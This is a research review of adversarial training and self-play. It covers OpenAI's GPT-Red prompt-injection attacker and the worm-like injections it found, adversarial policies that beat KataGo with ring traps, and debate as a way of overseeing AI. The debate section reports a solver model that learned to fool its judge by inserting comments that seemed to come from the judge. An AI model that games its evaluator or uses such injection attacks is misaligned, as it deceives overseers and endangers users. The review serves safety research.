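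OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not get worse and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement includes no figures for either claim. If both claims are true, GPT-5.6 avoided the loss of usefulness that lowered some teams' scores so much in Amazon's contest.

### Responses from outside OpenAI

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that attackers cannot use it. This avoids the problem with releasing a shared model, but outside researchers also cannot run GPT-Red on their own systems or check the comparison with frozen attackers.

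TechRepublic notes that the GPT-5.6 results come from OpenAI's own tests, and that independent tests are needed to find out how well the results apply elsewhere. It also recommends measures that do not depend on the model's resistance to attacks, such as giving agents only the access they need and requiring a person to approve payments.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found attacks that spread between agents in a simulation, somewhat like a computer worm. OpenAI planned to train future models against these attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports similar advice from outside commentators, who thought businesses should also limit which agents can write to files or send messages.

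These recommendations concern a part of defence that the models trained against GPT-Red never practise. In training, those models receive a fixed set of tools and can only decide how to respond to what they read. Someone designing a real system can remove a tool, which protects against attacks that nobody has found yet.

### Does one model need both roles?

The models trained against GPT-Red became more robust without attacking anything themselves, as AdvGame's defenders had. These results suggest that the training doesn't require one model to play both roles. The benefit may instead come from each side repeatedly facing problems that the other has made harder.

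That leaves open whether training one model to both attack and defend would help further. Wallace and colleagues cite Self-RedTeam as one of the closest earlier systems and say they greatly scaled up its approach, but they do not test how the two compare. Comparing the published scores would be meaningless because GPT-Red used far more computing power and a wider range of scenarios.

GPT-Red is also not purely an attack specialist, because it started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already trained to resist attacks by earlier versions of GPT-Red. Like the students in New York, it learned to defend before it learned to attack. The defensive training may have helped it recognise which attacks would fail, or may have made no difference. OpenAI could test this by training another attacker from a copy of GPT-5.5 without the defensive training and comparing the two.

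OpenAI also does not report how well GPT-Red resists attacks after learning to make them. It could run the same injection tests on GPT-Red and on GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from. A clear improvement would be direct evidence that attacking teaches a model to defend. If GPT-Red did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because training a model to write malicious instructions might also make it more willing to follow them.

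## Go programs trained by self-play and the attacks that beat them

GPT-Red trained against models with different weights, whereas programs that play the board game Go usually train against copies of themselves. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, had played itself tens of millions of times and was far better than any human. Researchers still managed to train a much weaker program that beat it in nearly every game. KataGo had practised attack and defence equally, but always against an opponent with the same blind spot.

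### How KataGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of future positions it examines per move.

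KataGo trains by playing against itself. The training procedure then adjusts the network to bring its first guess at a move closer to the move the search ranked highest, and its estimate of winning closer to the actual result. The adjusted network plays the next games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that the games progress from easy to hard because the opponent improves along with the learner. By 2022, KataGo had trained on about 57 million of these games.

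There were good reasons to expect such a player to have no simple weakness. If one copy found a trick that won games, training would make the trick more common, and the other copy would learn to counter it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play also approach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

A program can beat every strong opponent it meets and still play some positions badly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (beating strong opponents) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every legal position). It uses Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for an exact solver to check each move. Full-sized Go is far too large for that, so researchers look for KataGo's errors by training other programs to exploit them.

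### An attacker that played only KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could check which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but had no access to its weights. Because an untrained program would lose every game to KataGo, the attacker began against early, weak versions and faced stronger ones as it started to win.

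The first attacker won by exploiting KataGo's habit of passing too early. A game ends when both players pass in turn, and KataGo, playing without search, passed when its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. The attacker then passed too and won under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

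They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until a move or so before the attacker captures the ring.

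The table shows how often this attacker beat KataGo without the passing rule. KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Deeper search helped, but 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 83 per cent, and the final drop could be chance. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits to reconsider five positions in which it had made its losing mistake, it chose a losing move in all five.

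### Beginners beat the attacker

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the attacker with both black and white stones. The attacker then played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and earned a novice's ranking. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

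This attack specialist was therefore a poor defender, able to beat a superhuman program but unable to protect its own stones from a beginner. It sometimes surrounded KataGo's ring and then let it escape, and Wang and colleagues suspect it may misjudge rings itself. Schneier's question about what a designer has broken would be a poor test here, because the attacker's success depended on a flaw in one opponent.

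Other Go programs had the fault too. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the strategy by studying records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the server's top-ranked program, a bot running KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people later used the strategy against several more programs.

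The attacker discovered the trick over about a million games. Pelrine learned it by reading about those games, though he was already an expert. Defending against the trick is even easier, because a novice who has been told about it can avoid it.

### Why neither copy punishes the mistake

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a player can practise endlessly against itself and keep an obvious weakness. Suppose a program starts by playing rock 60 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors never. Against a copy of itself, paper wins 60 per cent of games and never loses, while rock never wins and loses 40 per cent. Training therefore makes paper more common until the program always plays it. Every practice game is then a draw, so the results don't reveal that scissors would beat the program every time.

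The Go results form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats people, the attacker beats KataGo, and people beat the attacker. The attacker is like a player who always plays scissors, who beats anyone who always plays paper but loses to anyone who plays rock. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average.

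If the program tried scissors once in a hundred games, it would soon learn that scissors won. A trap in Go takes many moves to build, so random experimentation finds it far less often. Suppose, for illustration, that a trap needs five moves in a row, each of which KataGo would make only one time in a hundred. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. With one opportunity per game, the chance of it occurring at all in 57 million games would be about 0.6%. Wang and colleagues' attacker had an easier task because crude early traps already worked against weaker versions of KataGo, and the attacker could refine them.

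Both copies also make the same estimate of whether a ring is safe. If a ring does appear in self-play and the network rates it as safe, the copy that owns it has no reason to protect it and the other has no reason to surround it. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm the estimate.

David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments. He says self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but ring-shaped groups are rare, so the network has too little data to learn them and does not generalize to them from other groups. He also suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group and cannot detect when that information has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

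In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report a position that fits this explanation. Black was winning, but a Go program they had trained gave White, on average, a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone, breaking the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent.

They also tried starting an attacker from KataGo's own weights. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly begun to improve. This was a single run, and the attacker might have improved later, but the result is a reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' argument that an attacker identical to the defender is well placed to expose its blind spots. A copy of KataGo would presumably also rate the ring as safe, and so would not attack it.

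An attacker that Wang and colleagues started from an early version of KataGo found a different weakness. It exploited the rule against early passing by creating positions in which any move except a pass loses stones. The researchers had written that rule, so the attacker had not inherited the weakness from KataGo's training.

More self-play does not seem to remove the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues trained two Go programs from scratch, and both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger. A weak player may be partly protected by accident. Wang and colleagues saw an early version of KataGo survive a related attack because, like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save its stones.

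### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began the first repair in December 2022. He hand-picked positions with rings and started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

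Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair. They trained two attackers against the December 2023 version. One used rings, and the other used a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Wu explains that this rule almost never affects the right move, and that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule does. He added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Both had almost stopped working by May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues soon trained another attacker that used a larger ring.

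In their second defence, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. With a little search, each version could beat nearly all the earlier attackers.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Most Go programs instead use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to detect that a large group forms a ring. The vision transformer program played at about the level of a top professional, and the original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

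New attackers beat all three defences. The last column gives the total computing power used to train each attacker, including any used to train an earlier attacker it was built from, as a share of the computing power used to train the defender.

| Defended program | New attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | | 6% |
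| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First separate attacker | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second separate attacker | 91% | 5% | | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | | | 78% | 467% |

The nine rounds gave some protection. The two attackers trained outside the series won most games at 512 visits, where the program is superhuman, but hardly any at 4,096. The last attacker in the series still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, so the program remained vulnerable even with deep search. The defended program was also slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of its games to the old, undefended KataGo.

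The 467 per cent figure overstates how hard the transformer was to beat, because the transformer had received little training and its attacker carried over a great deal of training from the original attacker. The extra training needed to beat the transformer used about three-quarters as much computing power as training the transformer did.

Nearly all the new attacks used rings. Human players see these attacks as minor variations, and someone who can stop one can stop them all. KataGo learned to stop each ring it practised against but not rings in general, much as Tensor Trust players blocked exact repeats of an attack better than variants.

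The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not to blame. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is the most likely explanation, because playing only an opponent of identical strength and habits may discourage exploration. They did not train a program without self-play for comparison, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Later changes to Go programs

Other researchers have combined the two kinds of network in a hybrid, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Tseng and colleagues summarise it as stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and more robust to rings, though still vulnerable.

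KataGo began supporting transformers too in July 2026. The project described them as stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, and in late August it announced that self-play would soon switch to them. Stronger play does not show that the weakness has been fixed, since Tseng and colleagues' programs became easier to exploit as they improved. The new networks may still resist attacks better than the 2024 transformer if they have trained on rings, which that one had not. A convincing test would involve training a new attacker against them, because beating the old attackers has never meant that a version was safe.

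### How far this applies to language models

Tseng and colleagues expect language models to be harder to protect than Go programs. Unlike a chatbot, KataGo is far better than people at its task, faces attackers that can only place stones or pass, and can resist attacks without becoming less useful.

Repairs to software can be just as narrow. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), one AI agent changed a program's code to stop attacks while another kept attacking it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, the change stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way past it. The rounds came from continuing contests between the same agents, so they are not independent tests. Repairing software also differs from training a model to resist attacks.

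Self-play between language models can also stall because of how the players are rewarded. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets problems for a solver and gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds only occasionally. A clever enough challenger can keep the solver at that success rate with problems that teach it nothing useful, so the solver stops improving. Go does not have this flaw because players are rewarded only for winning.

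Language models might do better than Go programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games, so it never saw situations that its own play didn't produce. Language models learn first from text written by people, and Self-RedTeam's attacker starts from a public collection of requests, so both the attacker and the defender are exposed to ideas they would not have produced themselves.

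Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, if researchers could produce varied attacks with less computing power. OpenAI applied a similar idea on a much larger scale when it used several defenders to vary GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-6 Astra's results against unfamiliar attackers suggest that this kind of training may protect against new attacks better than KataGo's did.

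The attackers in these experiments also benefited from being able to play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can block a user who makes thousands of suspicious attempts. Tseng and colleagues also propose defences that keep updating while an attacker is still learning. Neither measure protects a model whose weights anyone can download. Keeping the weights private would not be enough either, since Pelrine learned his strategy from games against KataGo and then used it to beat Leela Zero.

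## Debate: one model arguing both sides

In debate, as in KataGo's training, a model plays against a copy of itself, but the copies attack each other's claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most experiments since have measured whether a judge reaches the right answer after hearing a debate, not whether the debaters get better at spotting their own mistakes. The closest test of the latter, from November 2026, trained models to respond to their own objections. After training, the models gave up correct answers far less often, but they also rejected more of the valid objections.

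### How a debate works

Two copies of a model each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training makes winning statements more likely. After training, a user can ask the model a question and take its answer without a debate.

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 100. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 100. The right answer is 25, but Alice, the first debater, says 26 because she wrongly counted 91 as prime. Each time Bob, her opponent, disputes a count, Alice has to split that range in two and give a count for each half.

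| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 (1–50), 11 (51–100) | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 (51–75), 5 (76–100) | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 (76–88), 3 (89–100) | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 (89–94), 1 (95–100) | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 (89–91), 0 (92–94) | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 (89–90), 1 (91) | 91 |

The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six sums and one number. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had said 25, she could have given a true count at every step, and Bob could not have won.

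Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H be a quick check the judge can run. A single model can convince the judge of a claim about a question q by producing a statement x that passes H(q, x). With an opponent, x must pass H(q, x, y) for every possible reply y, so the judge can settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

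*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect the higher reward even when its computing time is limited, as any real debater's is. This gives reason to hope that self-play will favour honesty, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both copies become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and are then beaten by a copy that starts lying again.

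Debate resembles attack and defence in that each copy of the model protects its own answer while looking for a flaw in the other's, and one flaw can be enough to win. But a debater attacks a claim, and the attack succeeds if the judge believes it. A false objection that persuades the judge is rewarded as much as a sound one, whereas a software exploit either works or doesn't. A debater that notices a mistake in its own answer also has no reason to point it out, because changing its answer would lose the debate. At best, it learns to start with a better answer next time.

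### Early experiments on judges

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program, saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong one, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time. The debaters chose pixels by search, with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows that honesty had an advantage when both sides played well. It does not show that a model would learn to be honest.

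In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. With a debate, model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without one. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. For comparison, the study also tested consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer, right or wrong. There, more persuasive models made the judges less accurate.

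That comparison overstated the benefit of debate. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael of New York University pointed out that the AI judge in the study had believed the lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Much of the benefit in the story experiments also probably came from the debaters quoting a story the judge could not see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

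Neither study changed the debaters' weights. Another researcher's attempt to do so had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried again in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on debate transcripts, then had it write pairs of speeches for the same side and trained it towards whichever speech their judge rated more convincing. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had also trained to be less gullible.

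Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debate training, but Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained consultants. They also showed the judge speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. The judge apparently gained more from hearing a case for each answer than from hearing the debaters attack each other's arguments.

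### Mixed results in 2026

Later work on judges has had mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one copy of a model solve a programming or logic problem and another copy, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. They compared this with having the first copy argue for its solution unopposed. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions.

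The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals after the first criticism made no measurable difference, which again suggests that the back-and-forth does little to help the judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known technologies. People chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Guessing between two statements would give 50 per cent, so the score after debate is not far above chance. Because people started below 50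 per cent, even random changes of mind would have raised their score.

Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

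### Training one model to solve and criticise

Judges can become more accurate without the debaters learning anything about their own weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, comes closer to the question about dual roles because it compares a model trained both to solve problems and to criticise solutions with a model trained only to solve them. In the first model, both roles used the same weights. The problems were competition-style mathematics, and a weaker model acted as judge. In each round, the judge voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

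The dual-role model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the model trained only to solve. A model trained with an automatic answer checker instead of a judge reached 77.3 per cent. The gap between the dual-role and solver-only models widened later in training. The solver-only model's accuracy fell as it learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge itself, while the dual-role model largely kept its accuracy.

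The critic made the judge harder to fool, which kept the solver's rewards more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is a more likely reason for the higher peak than the solver's practice at criticism. They did not test whether the dual-role model could find more of the mistakes in its own solutions, or whether a critic with separate weights would have worked as well. They warn that, with shared weights, the two roles may interfere with each other's learning.

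The critic's behaviour is not encouraging either. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct work. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every round by writing long criticisms. The debate rewarded the critic for objecting whether or not there was a mistake. When the researchers instead rewarded it for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately.

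Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to improve. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Its researchers imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding an ordinary critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the critic's strongest objections did not significantly improve accuracy further. They used only 28 questions and did not change any weights, so they could easily have missed a benefit that is small or appears only after long training.

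### Finding faults in one's own answers

Without special training, models seem to be poor judges of their own side in a debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of winning against an identical copy. In 95 per cent of these debates, both copies put their own chance above 50 per cent. When told that the true chance was 50 per cent, both still gave a figure above that in about 62 per cent of debates.

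In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to handle objections to their own answers. The model answers a question, then writes the strongest objection it can to that answer. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the objection's answer is right, and gives a final answer. A program checks the answers and the judgment against the known solution and rewards the model accordingly.

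Abbasloo and Cheng tested the models on 327 questions, with objections from 17 sources: 15 other models, the model's original version and the model itself. The table shows what happened when exactly one side had the right answer.

| Model | Ended on its own right answer after a wrong objection | Ended on the right answer after a correct objection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
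| Qwen3 8B, after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Before training, the models almost always changed their answers when challenged. Afterwards they kept their right answers, but they accepted only about half of the correct objections. If the models had started out right and wrong equally often, Qwen would have ended on the right answer about 71 per cent of the time, up from 69 per cent before training, and Gemma 72 per cent, up from 59 per cent. So for Qwen, much of the reported 12.3-point improvement depends on how often the model was right to begin with.

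Training a model on its own objections does more than make it change its answers less often. In another test, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of a model the same first answers and objections from outside models. The versions trained on their own objections beat the originals by 6 to 14 points. Versions trained only to answer, to revise their answers, or to judge their answers before committing to them gained at most 1.4 points. On Gemma, the version trained on its own objections still did better than the original when the original changed its answer just as rarely.

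This is good evidence that a model can learn to defend its answers by practising on its own objections. It is weaker evidence that attacking teaches defence, because the model was never rewarded for writing good objections. Its objections were only practice material, much as the fixed attacker's attacks were for AdvGame's defenders. Abbasloo and Cheng also tried objections unrelated to the answer, which produced slightly less than half the gain, so part of the benefit came from getting used to disagreement.

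Their comparison does not include a model trained only to criticise, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied something close to one in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one set of Qwen2.5 models only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether their own solutions were right.

| Model size (weights) | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to check | Checking accuracy: before training | Checking accuracy: trained to solve | Checking accuracy: trained to check |
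|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, but practice at solving did not reliably improve checking. Security teachers hope for the same kind of transfer, from finding faults to building something sound. However, the checking scores in the table are for another model's solutions, and the advantage over solver training almost disappeared in the largest model. The checkers also practised on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and were rewarded for being correct, so a debater rewarded for winning may not learn the same thing.

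Other training methods also suggest that models need specific practice at checking. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) trained a smaller model on transcripts of its debates with larger ones. The smaller model learned to correct its own mistakes only when the transcripts included the debaters' reflections on their own answers and the larger models' feedback. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that learned to revise its solutions using its own feedback got 29.8 per cent right at the first attempt. The figure was 23.7 per cent after ordinary training and 31.2 per cent when the feedback came from a specially trained checker. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that training one model both to answer alone and to respond to other answers in a debate improved both skills.

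None of these studies compares a model trained to argue both sides with one trained only to criticise and one trained only to persuade. Researchers could train three copies of a model, one in each way, on the same number of examples, then have each copy look for mistakes in its own new answers. They would have to count false alarms as well as mistakes found, since a model that objected to everything would find every mistake.

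### Do copies miss the same errors?

A critic with the same weights as the solver may overlook the same mistake, as both copies of KataGo did with rings. The judge then receives no objection and may conclude that the answer is sound.

Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or built on the same base, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Copies of one model presumably share even more errors.

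Irving and colleagues used copies anyway because shared weights keep the debaters evenly matched. If one were much stronger, it might be able to tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. They also suggested letting each copy see the other's internal calculations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect. Neither measure addresses an honest mistake that both copies make.

A copy of a model asked to look for faults can notice something it missed while writing. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, the critic was the same model as the solver. It led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, though the judge still accepted some.

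Replacing the copy with a different critic does not always help. When Abbasloo and Cheng took the objections from a larger Qwen model during training, the gain on standard tests was 5.1 points, compared with 5.9 when the model wrote its own. But the larger model came from the same family and may have missed many of the same problems.

*A²utoLPBench* (2026) used a critic from another developer. Its problems ask a model to turn a written description, such as a plan for moving supplies between regions, into equations and solve them. Criticism from DeepSeek-V4 corrected eight of MiMo-V2.5's wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. In one case, MiMo's equations allowed supplies to move only directly between two regions, and DeepSeek's criticism pointed to the indirect routes that the problem allowed. When DeepSeek was the solver, criticism from MiMo made two right answers wrong,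 and a copy of DeepSeek gave the cleanest result. DeepSeek was also the better solver, so its success as MiMo's critic may be due as much to its ability as to a tendency to make different mistakes.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and compared their written verdicts with those from probes, small programs that predict a verdict from a model's internal activity. Of the false claims, 13.3 per cent were accepted by both models in writing, and 9.1 per cent by both probes. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as closely correlated as those in the written verdicts (0.28 compared with 0.25).
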